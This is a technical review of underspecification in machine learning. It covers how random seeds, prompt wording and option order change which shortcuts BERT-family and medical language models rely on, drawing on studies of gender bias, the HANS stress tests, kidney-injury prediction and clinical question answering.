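| Patient | Correct answer | Score with w = 0.9 | Score with w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and phrase | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Finding, no phrase | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Phrase, no finding | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The two models give a patient with fluid on the lungs who has not yet been referred scores of 0.9 and 0.3, which fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Under squared error, the risk at a new hospital is d(1 − w)², where d is the share of patients who have exactly one of the two features. If d is 0.2, the risk is 0.002 for w = 0.9 and 0.098 for w = 0.3. In training d was zero, so both models had zero held-out risk.

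The random seed can determine whether a model relies more on the finding or the phrase. Suppose the model starts with weight a for the finding and weight b for the phrase. Training adjusts each weight in proportion to its effect on the error, and since the two features always agree, both weights change by the same amount at every step. The sum a + b moves to 1, but the difference a − b never changes. A model that starts at a = 0.5 and b = −0.3 ends at 0.9 and 0.1, while one that starts at −0.1 and 0.3 ends at 0.3 and 0.7. Training adds 0.4 to each weight in both cases, so the random starting point alone determines which feature dominates. Real networks are far more complicated, and the order of the examples also affects them, but wherever two cues agree, the training data still does not determine which one they should use.

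A small change to the data turns this into a structural failure. Suppose 200 of 1,000 training patients have heart failure, and doctors forget to record the fluid in 20 of their notes but always write the phrase. These 20 patients have a score of 1 − w. A model with w = 0.9 misses them and is 98% accurate, while a model with w = 0.3 finds them all. The squared-error risk is now 0.02w², which is lowest at w = 0, so training shifts the weight onto the phrase from any starting point, and retraining with a new seed would not change the result.

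Retraining with different seeds can therefore only partly diagnose why a model fails a stress test. If the retrained models' results vary widely, the pipeline is underspecified. If they all fail in the same way, the cause may be structural, or an equally accurate model without the shortcut may exist but the training method may be so biased toward simple cues that it never produces one.

### The test for underspecification

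The protocol of D'Amour and colleagues puts this diagnosis into practice:

1. Fix the data, the type of model and the training code.
2. Train many models that differ only in the random seed.
3. Confirm that their held-out scores are close together.
4. Run all of them on stress tests that a model could fail by using a shortcut.

They then check whether the models differ more on the stress test than on the held-out test. They also check whether the held-out score predicts the stress result, because if it did, a developer could keep the most accurate model. Finally, they look for systematic differences between the models, which are signs that the models have learned different rules rather than just made different scattered mistakes.

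Changing the seed explores only a small part of F*. Another learning rate or a slightly different architecture might produce models that no change of seed would. The protocol can therefore show that a pipeline is underspecified, but stable results across seeds would not rule out underspecification.

For language, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT-large, the larger of Google's two original BERT models, five times with different seeds. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model 20 times for every task, which gave 100 models per task.

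### Gender and occupation in 100 models

One task was sentence similarity, in which a model rates how close two sentences are in meaning. The stress test compares an occupation with "a woman" and "a man" in otherwise identical sentences:

difference = sim("a woman is walking", "a doctor is walking") − sim("a man is walking", "a doctor is walking").

A model without a gendered association for doctors should give a difference of about zero. The researchers calculated the difference for many occupations and correlated it with the share of women in each, taken from US labour statistics. A high correlation means the model associates "nurse" more with "woman" and "mechanic" more with "man", in line with who does these jobs.

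The other task was pronoun resolution, which means identifying whom a pronoun refers to. In "The surgeon told the visitor that her shift had ended", only the surgeon can have a shift, so "her" must refer to the surgeon. A model that relies on occupational gender will be less likely to link "her" than "his" to the surgeon. The researchers measured this difference for each occupation and again correlated it with the labour statistics.

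| Task | Held-out score | Correlation with occupational gender statistics | Rank correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | 0.87 to 0.90 (correlation with human ratings) | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Pronoun resolution | 96.0% to 96.5% (accuracy) | 0.26 to 0.51 | 0.08 |

The labour statistics account for 9% of the variation between occupations in the least gendered similarity model and 49% in the most gendered one (these shares are the squared correlations). For pronouns, D'Amour and colleagues note that earlier work found correlations between 0.31 and 0.55 across systems of quite different designs. Changing only the seed produced a range about as wide.

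These correlations are an imperfect measure of how much a model relies on gender, because they show how closely the model's differences match the labour statistics but not how large those differences are. A model with tiny differences in exactly the right order would score 1, while a model with large but erratic differences could score 0.3.

The similarity results are also evidence that the models had learned different rules, because their ratings differed along a familiar gender stereotype, and random errors would not have produced that pattern. D'Amour and colleagues looked for the main way in which ratings differed across the 20 fine-tunings of a single pretrained model. At its extremes, this pattern involved occupations with a strong gender imbalance. Some of the models rated sentences about a man and a nurse, or a woman and a carpenter, as clearly dissimilar, while others did not.

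### Whether accuracy requires the gendered cue

Across the 100 models, the rank correlation between scores on the held-out test and scores on the gender test was 0.21 for sentence similarity (95% interval about 0 to 0.4) and 0.08 for pronoun resolution (about −0.1 to 0.3). A value of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relation. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that an accurate model does not need strong gendered correlations.

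That conclusion is sound for the range of scores they observed, but the range is narrow. All the held-out scores lie within 0.03 of each other in one task and within half a percentage point in the other. When one quantity hardly varies, its correlation with anything else tends to be weak, particularly if some of the variation comes from chance in the test set. The result is therefore weak evidence about how gendered a much less accurate model would be.

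The experiment suggests that a developer could have had a considerably less gendered model without losing accuracy. It doesn't show that a model could do without the gendered cue altogether, since the lowest correlations were 0.3 and 0.26. The first finding is more useful to anyone choosing between trained models, although the held-out score gives almost no help in telling which model is less gendered.

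### The pretraining seed

Both pretraining and fine-tuning contributed to the spread. Models that shared a pretraining seed tended to cluster, especially in pronoun resolution, where some groups of 20 showed weaker gendered correlations than others. The pretraining seed also affected held-out scores, but this effect seemed largely independent of its effect on gendered correlations. When a team fine-tunes a downloaded model, the model's gendered behaviour therefore depends partly on a random seed the team did not choose.

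D'Amour and colleagues tested this more directly with StereoSet, a benchmark that needs no fine-tuning. Each item has a gap and three ways to fill it: one fits a social stereotype, one goes against it and one makes no sense. The benchmark combines two percentages into a single score,

score = L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50,

where L is how often the model prefers a sensible option to the senseless one, and S is how often it prefers the stereotyped option to the opposite one. A model that always avoids nonsense and shows no preference for stereotypes has L = 100 and S = 50, which gives a score of 100.

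The five pretrained models' scores differed by up to 3.35 points. According to D'Amour and colleagues, that exceeded the gap among the top six models on the public leaderboard, which differed in size, design and training data. The spread is modest in absolute terms, though, and the leaderboard gaps were evidently small too. If L is 90, raising S from 60 to 62 lowers the score from 72 to 68.4, so a difference of less than two percentage points in stereotype preference is enough to produce the 3.35-point spread.

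The models varied more in preferring stereotypes than in avoiding nonsense. Avoiding nonsense is close to what pretraining rewards, while preferring a stereotype is rewarded only where the text happens to contain it. Scores for separate categories, such as gender or religion, also varied more than the overall score, so two models with the same overall score can favor different stereotypes.

### Word overlap in natural language inference

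The widest differences appear in natural language inference, and the earliest evidence there predates D'Amour and colleagues. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned one pretrained BERT-base model 100 times on MNLI, a large inference dataset of general English. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the small final classifier and the order of the training examples.

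They tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to detect three shortcuts. A model may assume that a premise implies any sentence made from its words (word overlap), any unbroken stretch of the premise, or any complete clause within it. These rules usually give the right answer in MNLI. HANS includes pairs for which they work and pairs for which they fail, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" followed by "The lawyer visited the doctor".

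All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI. On the HANS pairs where word overlap gives the wrong answer, their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, while guessing would score 50%. The table breaks these pairs down by grammatical construction.

| Construction | Sentence that does not follow | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctor | 0% | 19% | 66% |
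| Preposition | The tourist by the manager saw the artists → The artists saw the manager | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised → The author saw the judge | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge → The athlete saw the judge | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor → The student stopped the doctor | 0% | 1% | 4% |

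Four of the rows fit underspecification very well. The models had the same pretraining, training data and accuracy, but some almost always followed the shortcut while others usually did not. But every model failed on the passive sentences. A structural failure would produce this pattern, but so could a training method that never finds the better rule.

Even the best model reached only 55% accuracy over all five constructions, barely better than guessing. Some of McCoy and colleagues' models relied less on the shortcut than others, but none had reliably learned the grammar. As in the gender experiments, the random seed affected how much a model relied on the shortcut, but no seed eliminated that reliance entirely.

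In a patient's record, a model making a similar error would read "The mother of the patient has diabetes" and conclude that the patient has diabetes, because the sentence contains the unbroken string "the patient has diabetes". HANS has general sentences of this form, such as "The managers near the scientist shouted", which does not imply that the scientist shouted. The 100 models got between 0% and 35% of these right.

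D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with their five versions of BERT-large, again fine-tuning each 20 times. Accuracy on MNLI varied by no more than about one percentage point, while results on HANS varied widely and depended on both seeds. They also ran a second set of stress tests, which add spelling mistakes or empty phrases such as "and true is true". Performance on one stress test was only weakly related to performance on another, so a model that does not rely on word overlap may still fail on misspelled text.

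### Replication with 25 pretraining seeds

Five pretraining runs are few for judging how much the pretraining seed matters. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), some of whom also worked on the original study, pretrained BERT-base 25 times. They froze each model, trained five small pronoun-resolution classifiers on top of it, and tested them on Winogender, a set of 720 sentences covering 60 occupations.

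The models' correlation with occupational gender statistics ranged from 0.1 to 0.7, while their accuracy was 62.6%, give or take 1.2 points. This range of correlations is wider than in the original experiment and includes models with very little gendered behaviour. Accuracy was measured on the Winogender sentences themselves, so it is not a held-out score in the usual sense, but the less gendered models were no worse at resolving these pronouns.

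McCoy and colleagues conjectured that repeating the pretraining would make models vary even more, and the results of Sellam and colleagues support this. On the HANS pairs where the shortcuts fail, two models gave the same answer 88.3% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 81.9% of the time if they did not. Accuracy on these pairs varied by nearly 20 percentage points depending on the pretraining seed.

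Sellam and colleagues emphasise that agreement dropped more on HANS (6.4 points) than on MNLI (3.5 points). Disagreement rose by 55% on both, however, from 11.7% to 18.1% on HANS and from 6.4% to 9.9% on MNLI. A new pretraining seed seems to make models differ more in general. The differences are larger on HANS because the training data leaves so much undetermined there to begin with.

### Is the spread only noise?

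A model may do well on a finite test set by luck, because it happens to suit those particular examples, and the advantage then disappears on a fresh sample. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, showed that such luck accounts for nearly all the variation between seeds in a standard image-recognition task. Jordan trained the same network 60,000 times and split the test images into two halves. The runs that scored in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other.

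Jordan also found a simple formula for the variation that luck alone would produce. If a share εᵢ of all runs get example i wrong, and errors on different examples are independent, then the variance of the test score is

(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ),

where n is the number of examples. For the image task, this predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, and the actual value was 0.149.

Among the 100 models of McCoy and colleagues, two models gave the same label to an MNLI example 93.1% of the time on average, so εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) can average at most 0.0345. With 9,815 examples, the formula then gives a standard deviation from chance of up to 0.19 points. At that level, 100 models would typically span about 0.9 points, and these spanned 1.2. Most of the variation on MNLI could therefore be noise, and ranking these models by their MNLI scores would mean very little.

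HANS has 1,000 pairs for each construction, including a total of 5,000 pairs on which word overlap gives the wrong answer. Mean accuracy on these 5,000 pairs was 28%, with a standard deviation across models of 12 points, about 19 times the maximum of 0.6 points that chance could produce. HANS pairs follow templates and resemble one another, so errors on them are not independent. But a model that makes the same mistake on hundreds of similar sentences is following a rule, which is what HANS is designed to detect.

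Jordan's paper lists a shift between training and test data as an exception to the noise explanation, a case in which seeds produce real differences in quality. Underspecification predicts both noise on the held-out test and real differences on the stress test.

The gender results need a separate check because they rest on far fewer items. Every model was tested on the same occupations, so differences between models are real for those occupations but might not carry over to others. Sellam and colleagues averaged the five classifiers for each pretraining seed and obtained correlations of 0.45 ± 0.11. If the pretraining seed had made no difference, averages of random groups of five would have varied by only ± 0.05. The variance between seeds was nearly five times what chance in training the classifiers would explain.

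They then trained 25 new classifiers for each of five pretraining seeds. The average correlation was 0.368 for seed 0 and 0.571 for seed 1, and the difference remained significant (p = 0.009) after they accounted for the limited number of occupations. The p-value somewhat overstates the evidence, because seed 1 stood out from the other four and five seeds give ten possible pairs to compare. Even so, the two checks together make it unlikely that measurement noise explains the whole range from 0.1 to 0.7.

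The trained models' parameters provide further support. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports an analysis by Juneja and colleagues of the 100 models that McCoy and colleagues had trained. In that analysis, the models that did relatively well on word overlap and used grammar lay in a different basin of the loss landscape from those that failed badly and treated a sentence much like an unordered bag of words. Roughly, blending the parameters of two models from the same basin produces another model that fits the training data, while blending across basins produces one that fits it worse. If the groups differed only by luck in their test scores, there would be no reason to expect them to match a division in the parameters.

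### Does the spread shrink in larger models?

There is less evidence on the effect of model size. BERT-base has about 110 million parameters and BERT-large about 340 million, while current language models have billions. On pronoun resolution, the gender correlation ranged more widely in BERT-base (0.1 to 0.7) than in BERT-large (0.26 to 0.51). Model size may not explain the difference, because the BERT-base experiment included five times as many pretraining seeds, which widens a range by itself, and it froze the pretrained model, while the other study fine-tuned it.

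Jordan, in contrast, found that the larger model varied more between fine-tuning runs. On a paraphrase recognition task, the estimated real standard deviation between runs was 0.21 percentage points for BERT-base and 2.08 for BERT-large. Bigger models are therefore not always more consistent, but this result has little to do with shortcuts. Fine-tuning BERT-large is known to be unstable, and some runs turn out badly. Ordinary held-out scores reveal these bad runs if the test set is large enough, whereas underspecification does not affect those scores. Training longer with a smaller learning rate can reduce the instability.

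In their image experiments, D'Amour and colleagues included a larger model pretrained on far more data. It was more accurate and performed better on distorted images. But models trained with different seeds still differed more on several kinds of distorted image than on ordinary ones, so the increase in scale had not removed underspecification.

There is reason to expect some improvement in language models too. In the two-feature example, adding one type of patient, with the finding but without the phrase, would be enough to determine w. A larger body of training text contains more sentences in which a shortcut and the correct rule give different answers, and if models answer nearly every HANS pair correctly, their accuracy can vary little between seeds. Adding parameters alone does not guarantee this improvement, since it allows more ways of fitting the same data. The benefit of more text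 should therefore be greatest for general grammar and smallest for cues with few counterexamples in the available text, such as the phrasing habits of one hospital.

Testing this directly would be expensive. Each of the 25 pretraining runs for BERT-base took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips, and repeatedly pretraining a model with billions of parameters would cost far more. Developers usually release only one version, so outsiders cannot tell which of its behaviours would differ with another seed.

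### What a stress-test result describes

D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test result applies to one trained model, not to its architecture or training method. In McCoy and colleagues' data, the worst BERT model failed on 95% of the word-overlap pairs and the best failed on 45%. A researcher who had trained only one of these models could have measured its failure rate correctly but would have been wrong to attribute that rate to BERT in general.

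Comparing two training methods therefore requires several seeds of each, and the analysis has to account for chance in both the seeds and the test items. Sellam and colleagues developed the Multi-Bootstrap to do this. It repeatedly samples seeds and test items at random, with replacement, and recalculates the result each time. The p-value is the share of these samples in which the apparent improvement disappears.

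A significance test that leaves out either source of chance can mislead. When Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of making BERT less gendered, the average correlations were 0.256 and 0.192. Redrawing only the seeds gave a p-value of 0.005, which would normally count as strong evidence that one method was better. Redrawing only the occupations gave 0.053, and redrawing both gave 0.132, so the apparent advantage could easily have been chance.

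In the comparison of PubMedBERT, CORe and BioBERT on admission notes, PubMedBERT's diagnoses changed most with the patient's gender. The comparison cannot show whether pretraining only on biomedical articles caused this, because the public version of PubMedBERT comes from a single pretraining run. A second run on the same articles might have produced a model whose diagnoses changed less with gender. A hospital that uses the public version can still rely on the measurement, since it was made on that same model, but a developer deciding which texts to pretrain on would first need to repeat the pretraining with several seeds.

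## The kidney injury experiment and what it implies for clinical text

D'Amour and colleagues also looked for underspecification in a model that uses hospital records to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, 48 hours ahead. The records came from 703,782 US veterans and contained structured entries such as blood test results, but no free-text notes. The researchers trained 15 versions of the model, using five random seeds for each of three types of recurrent network (SRU, UGRNN and LSTM), which process a record one time step after another. On unchanged test records, the versions scored between 34.59 and 36.61 out of 100 on a form of AUPRC that adjusts for how common the injury is.

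### Why the time of a blood test predicts illness

Doctors diagnose acute kidney injury mainly from blood tests that show a rise in creatinine. The timing of each blood draw depends on the ward's schedule as well as on the patient.

| | Midnight to 6 am | 6 am to noon | Noon to 6 pm | 6 pm to midnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury, all records | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Number of creatinine tests | 332,743 | 320,068 | 89,379 | 67,765 |
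| Kidney injury, records with a creatinine test | 6.2% | 5.4% | 8.8% | 9.2% |

Kidney injury is about equally common at all hours, so the time of day alone barely helps predict it. The time of a creatinine test is more informative. About 81% of the tests took place before noon, presumably because wards take most of their routine blood samples then. An evening test is more likely to mean that a doctor was worried, so the rate of kidney injury is higher for evening tests, whatever their results. The number of blood tests also varies with the time of day, so it reflects hospital routine as well.

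D'Amour and Heller call such cues operational signals, as opposed to physiological signals, which come from the patient's body. An operational signal is real evidence as long as the hospital's schedule stays the same. If a hospital moved its routine blood tests to the evening, a model that relied on the old pattern would overestimate the risk for evening patients, even though their kidneys hadn't changed. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (Petersen, Potdevin et al., 2022) cites a more extreme case from medical imaging, in which a system for diagnosing hip fractures relied mainly on patient traits and hospital process variables, almost regardless of the X-ray.

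### Shifting the clock and removing tests

To find out how much the kidney models relied on clinical routine, D'Amour and colleagues changed the test records in two ways. They first shifted only the time of day. They then shifted the time and also removed blood tests not needed for the diagnosis, keeping only CHEM-7, a standard panel of seven measurements that includes creatinine. Neither change affects the patient's kidneys, so a model that used only the physiological signals in that panel should have scored about the same.

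The scores fell, ranging from 34.74 to 36.21 after the time shift and from 33.46 to 35.21 after both changes. D'Amour and colleagues also report that the scores spread out, but the published ranges seem to contradict this, because the widest is for unchanged records (34.59 to 36.61). The 34.59 is probably an error, since the paper also gives each version's score for four six-hour blocks of the day, and these put the weakest version at about 35.5 overall. With that correction, the gap between the best and worst versions grows from 1.1 points on unchanged records to 1.5 after the time shift and 1.7 after both changes.

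One can also use the scores by time of day to separate the effect of the seed from that of the network type. The table gives each type's average over its five seeds and the four blocks, with the gap between the best and worst seed in brackets.

| Network type | Unchanged records | Time shifted | Time shifted and tests removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRU | 35.65 (0.43) | 34.87 (0.34) | 33.70 (0.52) |
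| UGRNN | 35.57 (0.38) | 35.20 (0.45) | 34.35 (0.69) |
| LSTM | 36.39 (0.26) | 35.96 (0.40) | 34.99 (0.45) |

On unchanged records, SRU and UGRNN scored almost the same. After both changes, UGRNN was 0.65 points ahead, so a developer who chose between them on the ordinary test could have unknowingly picked the one that depended more on routine. The seed mattered less, moving scores by 0.26 to 0.43 points on unchanged records and by 0.45 to 0.69 after both changes. That spread grew slightly but stayed far below the 50 percentage points that McCoy and colleagues found on word overlap.

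Removing tests also doesn't fully isolate the effect of hospital routine, because a blood count or liver test can contain real evidence of illness, and a model that loses that evidence should do worse. The time shift does not have this problem, and on its own it lowered the averages by only 0.4 to 0.8 points.

### Two seeds, different patients

Average scores can stay close while the decisions for individual patients change. D'Amour and colleagues took two LSTM models that differed only in their seed and counted how often each one changed its decision when they altered the time and the selection of tests. Over all 16 combinations of real and assigned time block, the first model changed about 19,900 decisions and the second about 20,900, but only about 6,900 of these changes were the same in both.

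Some of this mismatch would occur with any two models, because small edits mostly change decisions for patients whose risk is close to the warning cut-off, and two models will rarely place exactly the same patients there. The direction of the changes is better evidence that the models had learned different rules. The table shows the changes for records from midnight to 6 am.

| Assigned time | Change in decision | First model | Second model | Shared |
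|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight to 6 am (tests removed only) | Warning withdrawn | 1,417 | 1,560 | 570 |
| | Warning added | 251 | 285 | 31 |
| Noon to 6 pm (tests removed, time shifted) | Warning withdrawn | 1,400 | 1,206 | 423 |
| | Warning added | 394 | 764 | 103 |

When only the tests changed, the two models added similar numbers of warnings. Assigning the records to the afternoon, when a creatinine test is a stronger sign of injury, produced 143 further warnings in the first model and 479 in the second. The second model had apparently learned a stronger link between afternoon tests and kidney injury, although both had the same design and training data.

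These changes are rare. The time block contains roughly 333,000 creatinine tests, and the first model changed about 0.5% of its decisions there. Most changes also came from removing tests rather than shifting the time, since removing tests alone produced counts about nine-tenths as high. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the seed affects how a model uses hospital routine, but weaker evidence that this would affect many patients.

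### A model without timestamps

D'Amour and colleagues then trained an LSTM without the timestamp. It scored 36.8, slightly above the best of the 15 versions that included it. This was a single run, but it indicates that a model can be accurate without the timestamp, so relying on it is a case of underspecification rather than a structural failure.

Removing the timestamp did not remove the information, however. The researchers attached a small classifier that read the network's internal state without influencing its training, and it identified the time of day with 85% accuracy. The model could presumably infer the time from other features, such as which tests a patient had. Although the information was available inside the model, its predictions may not have relied on it. Still, deleting one field may not be enough to remove a shortcut. Clinical notes contain even more indirect clues. For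 example, a note without gender words may still mention the patient's prostate.

### From coded records to clinical notes

The kidney models did not read notes, and the BERT experiments on pronouns, sentence similarity and inference used general text. So did a smaller experiment in the paper's appendix, in which D'Amour and colleagues trained 20 versions of word2vec, an older method that produces static embeddings, on news and Wikipedia text. All 20 scored between 76.2% and 76.7% on a test of word analogies. Their gender associations were consistently strong, but in many cases the random seed determined whether an association with race was statistically significant. Underspecification therefore affects word2vec as well as BERT, but applying the result to clinical notes remains an inference.

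The pattern appeared in very different kinds of data, which is one reason to accept the inference. D'Amour and Heller report it for every field they tried, including medical imaging. Models that detect eye disease from photographs of the retina differed more between seeds when tested on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. Models that recognise skin conditions had stable overall accuracy, but their accuracy for particular skin types depended on the seed.

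The mechanism is also likely to operate in clinical notes. It requires only two cues that usually agree in the training data, and notes record both hospital routine and the patient's condition. A line such as "repeat creatinine tonight" reflects the doctor's suspicion as well as the state of the kidneys. A model could learn to use either the suspicion or the lab values elsewhere in the note, and it would score well either way on held-out notes from the same hospital.

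Small datasets could make the variation worse. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), a study of BERT on general text, found that the seed had an especially large effect on smaller datasets, though it measured ordinary validation scores, not reliance on shortcuts. Most clinical studies train on only hundreds or thousands of documents. A clinical team that trained many models and kept the one with the best score on a small validation set might be choosing partly by luck, and it would still not know which cues the chosen model used.

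The conclusion might not carry over to clinical text, however. When a note states the answer plainly, as most social histories do for drug use, a second cue adds little, so the random seed has less effect on which cues the model uses. A phrase such as "comfort care" may predict death so well that the failure is structural, meaning that retrained models would all rely on the phrase. Retraining would then show little variation, and a developer could wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

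Chance also has a more limited role because most teams build their clinical models from the same few public models. Teams that start from the same model share its pretraining seed, so only the fine-tuning seed varies. Two hospitals' fine-tuned versions of that model may therefore have more similar shortcuts than two models from the experiments with several pretraining seeds. A hospital that prompts a finished model has no training seed of its own, although it still makes other arbitrary choices.

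### Seed variation in biomedical language models

The closest evidence from actual notes is the variation between Tan and colleagues' training runs, but those runs differed in more than the seed.

*Evaluation design conditions the expert-vs-auto MeSH gap* (2026) isolates the effect of the seed, but on research articles instead of notes. The study used BiomedBERT (formerly PubMedBERT) to find relevant articles for medical literature reviews, and compared the model's performance with subject headings chosen by experts and with those assigned automatically. The measure was work saved over sampling at 95% recall, which is the share of articles a reviewer could skip while still finding 95% of the relevant ones, minus the 5% that random skipping would allow.

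For a review on opioids, the automatic headings did better than the expert headings with four of the five seeds, by between 0.059 and 0.127, and worse with the fifth, by 0.082. The settings, the training data and its division into five parts were the same each time, so a researcher who had trained with only one seed could have reached either conclusion. The average difference over all five seeds was −0.048, a slight advantage for the automatic headings. Without the fifth seed, it would have been −0.081. For a review on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), the average difference was close to zero.

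These differences appeared in an ordinary evaluation, not a stress test. They show that a biomedical BERT model can be unstable on a small task, but they don't show that the seed changed which shortcuts the model used.

Fine-tuning a model with a new seed changes individual answers even when the average score is stable. *All Roads Lead to Rome?* (2023) cites work by Zhong and colleagues in which about 8% of answers on MNLI changed. At that rate, 80 of every 1,000 patients would get a different answer from an equally accurate copy of the same clinical model. The rate for clinical notes could be higher or lower, depending mostly on how many are ambiguous.

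### Prompt wording, option order and sampling

The wording of the instruction is one of the arbitrary choices in prompting a model. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested MedGemma, Google's medical language model, on 4,183 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter version, which is small by current standards. The correct answer was A for 32.2% of the questions.

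| Prompt | Accuracy | Share of answers that were "A" |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to answer with a letter | 47.6% | 45.9% |
| Question and options only | 43.0% | 41.2% |
| Instruction to reason step by step | 41.9% | 52.3% |
| Three worked examples, step by step | 40.8% | 68.4% |
| Three worked examples, answer with a letter | 35.7% | 76.0% |

The first two prompts are for the same task, but leaving out the instruction lowered the score by 4.6 percentage points. Adding worked examples lowered it more, and the model then chose A for three-quarters of the questions, a shortcut based on an answer's position instead of its content.

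The two step-by-step results are less reliable. Sadanandan and Behzadan limited each response to 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and their scoring program counted the first valid letter as the answer. In one published example, the model discussed the options in order, ran out of space before reaching a conclusion and was scored as answering A. The scoring may therefore explain some of the apparent preference for A and the loss of accuracy. Even so, the comparison shows how an average can hide changes in individual answers. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy by 5.7 percentage points, but it turned 750 right answers into wrong ones and 512 wrong answers into right ones, together 30% of the questions.

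Sensitivity to prompts is not always underspecification. An ordinary test shows that the last prompt in the table is worse than the first, so a developer can avoid it. Two prompts that score equally well but lead the model to use different cues are a harder problem. The gender test by Sakib and colleagues on discharge summaries comes closer to this case, because rewording the prompt lowered the share of changed answers by about four percentage points. The measured reliance on gender thus depended partly on the wording, though much less than on the disease.

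The order of the answer options is just as arbitrary. Sadanandan and Behzadan report that rearranging the options changed 59.1% of MedGemma's answers on average, but this figure is doubtful. In that experiment, accuracy fell to 27.3% after random shuffling and to 20.2%, which is worse than guessing, after each option moved by one place. In a separate test of 1,000 questions, each in four different orders, accuracy averaged 45.1% and varied little. The two results are hard to reconcile, and a scoring error in the first would explain the difference. In the second test, average agreement between the four orders was 70%, so the order still affected many answers.

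*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) cites a much smaller effect for GPT-4, an older but far larger model. Its accuracy fell by about 2.8% when the order of the options changed. Alkaeed describes the task in one place as general and medical question answering and in another as paraphrasing, so the result may not be a medical one. According to Alkaeed's summary of other research, larger general models were more stable under rewording, but an extra space or a polite phrase could change a model's answers.

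Prompts for extracting facts from clinical notes often list the permitted labels, such as "none", "current" and "past", much as an exam question lists options A to D. A developer has to choose their order, and the exam results are a reason to check whether that order affects the model's answers.

Accuracy also depends on how the developer obtains the answer. When Sadanandan and Behzadan compared the probabilities that MedGemma gave to the four letters, instead of letting it write a response, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 51.8%. Models often generate each word of a written response partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Sadanandan and Behzadan turned this random sampling off for the comparisons above, so it did not cause the differences between prompts.

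The size of the sampling effect varies greatly between models. In the *EQUITRIAGE* audit, Gemini-3-Flash almost always repeated its answer, while Nemotron-3-Super often gave different answers to vignettes that should have been identical. One answer per patient may be enough to test Gemini-3-Flash, but testing Nemotron-3-Super would take many repetitions to distinguish a real difference between women and men from sampling variation.

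Repetition does not help when the provider replaces the model with a new version. The new version may differ in training data and methods as well as random seed, so a difference between versions cannot be attributed to chance alone. Even if its average accuracy is the same, it may rely differently on hospital routine, gender or label order, and a stress test of the old version cannot reveal this.

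## Harder tests of current medical language models

When an edit to a medical text changes a model's answer, the model may have used a shortcut, or the edit may have changed the case itself. Researchers can check by showing the same versions to people with medical training. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, four language models and 36 medical students answered three yes-or-no questions about each patient: whether to manage the problem at home, whether to come in for a visit, and whether to use a further resource such as a lab test, scan or referral.

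The 800 texts in the dataset come from 200 originals. Fifty combine a summary of a cancer patient's case with the patient's question, 50 are health questions from Reddit, and 100 are exam vignettes and skin cases. Llama-3-8B rewrote the first two groups in four ways. It swapped the patient's gender, removed it, made the patient sound unsure ("kind of", "maybe") or made the language more colourful ("wow", "really"). None of these edits should affect treatment. For each of the other 100, GPT-4 played both doctor and patient in a conversation, then summarised the patient's answers.

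### Treatment advice from models and medical students

The models were GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and the medical model Palmyra-Med-70B, and newer models have since replaced all four. They almost never recommended home care, which the students suggested far more often (an average difference of about 37%). The researchers concluded that changes of gender and tone influenced the models more than the students. They based this on the mutual information between the answers to the original and edited texts,

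MI = Σ P(a, b) log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ],

where a is the answer to the original and b the answer to the edited version. A high value means that the first answer is a good guide to the second.

Mutual information between the answers before and after an edit is a poor measure of stability for a model that nearly always gives the same answer. Suppose a model recommends a test for 98% of patients and never changes its answer after an edit. Its mutual information is 0.10 (with natural logarithms) because its answers vary so little. A student who recommends tests for half the patients and reverses 20% of the answers after the edit scores 0.19, and so wrongly appears more stable. The models in the study recommended home care for almost nobody and extra resources for almost everybody, so their low scores are weak evidence that the edits affected them.

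The study's figures on agreement between students and models suggest that the students were more sensitive, at least to tone. The table shows how often the students' majority answer matched the models' majority answer for the 50 cancer cases.

| Version | Home care | Visit | Further resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38% | 82% | 68% |
| Gender swapped | 44% | 66% | 78% |
| Gender removed | 44% | 78% | 78% |
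| Uncertain tone | 54% | 90% | 66% |
| Colourful tone | 94% | 92% | 98% |

All four models recommended further resources for nearly every cancer patient, so the students must account for almost all of the rise from 68% to 98%. Three of the four models also recommended home care for almost none of them. By the same reasoning, the share of cases in which most students advised home care fell from about 62% to about 6% when the patient sounded more excited. This drop is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that human advice stayed mostly consistent.

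The students may have taken emphatic language as a sign of distress, or Llama may have changed more than the tone. No student saw two versions of the same case, so differences between individual students also contributed. The students agreed only modestly (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.2 to 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but such disagreement would not shift nearly all the advice in one direction.

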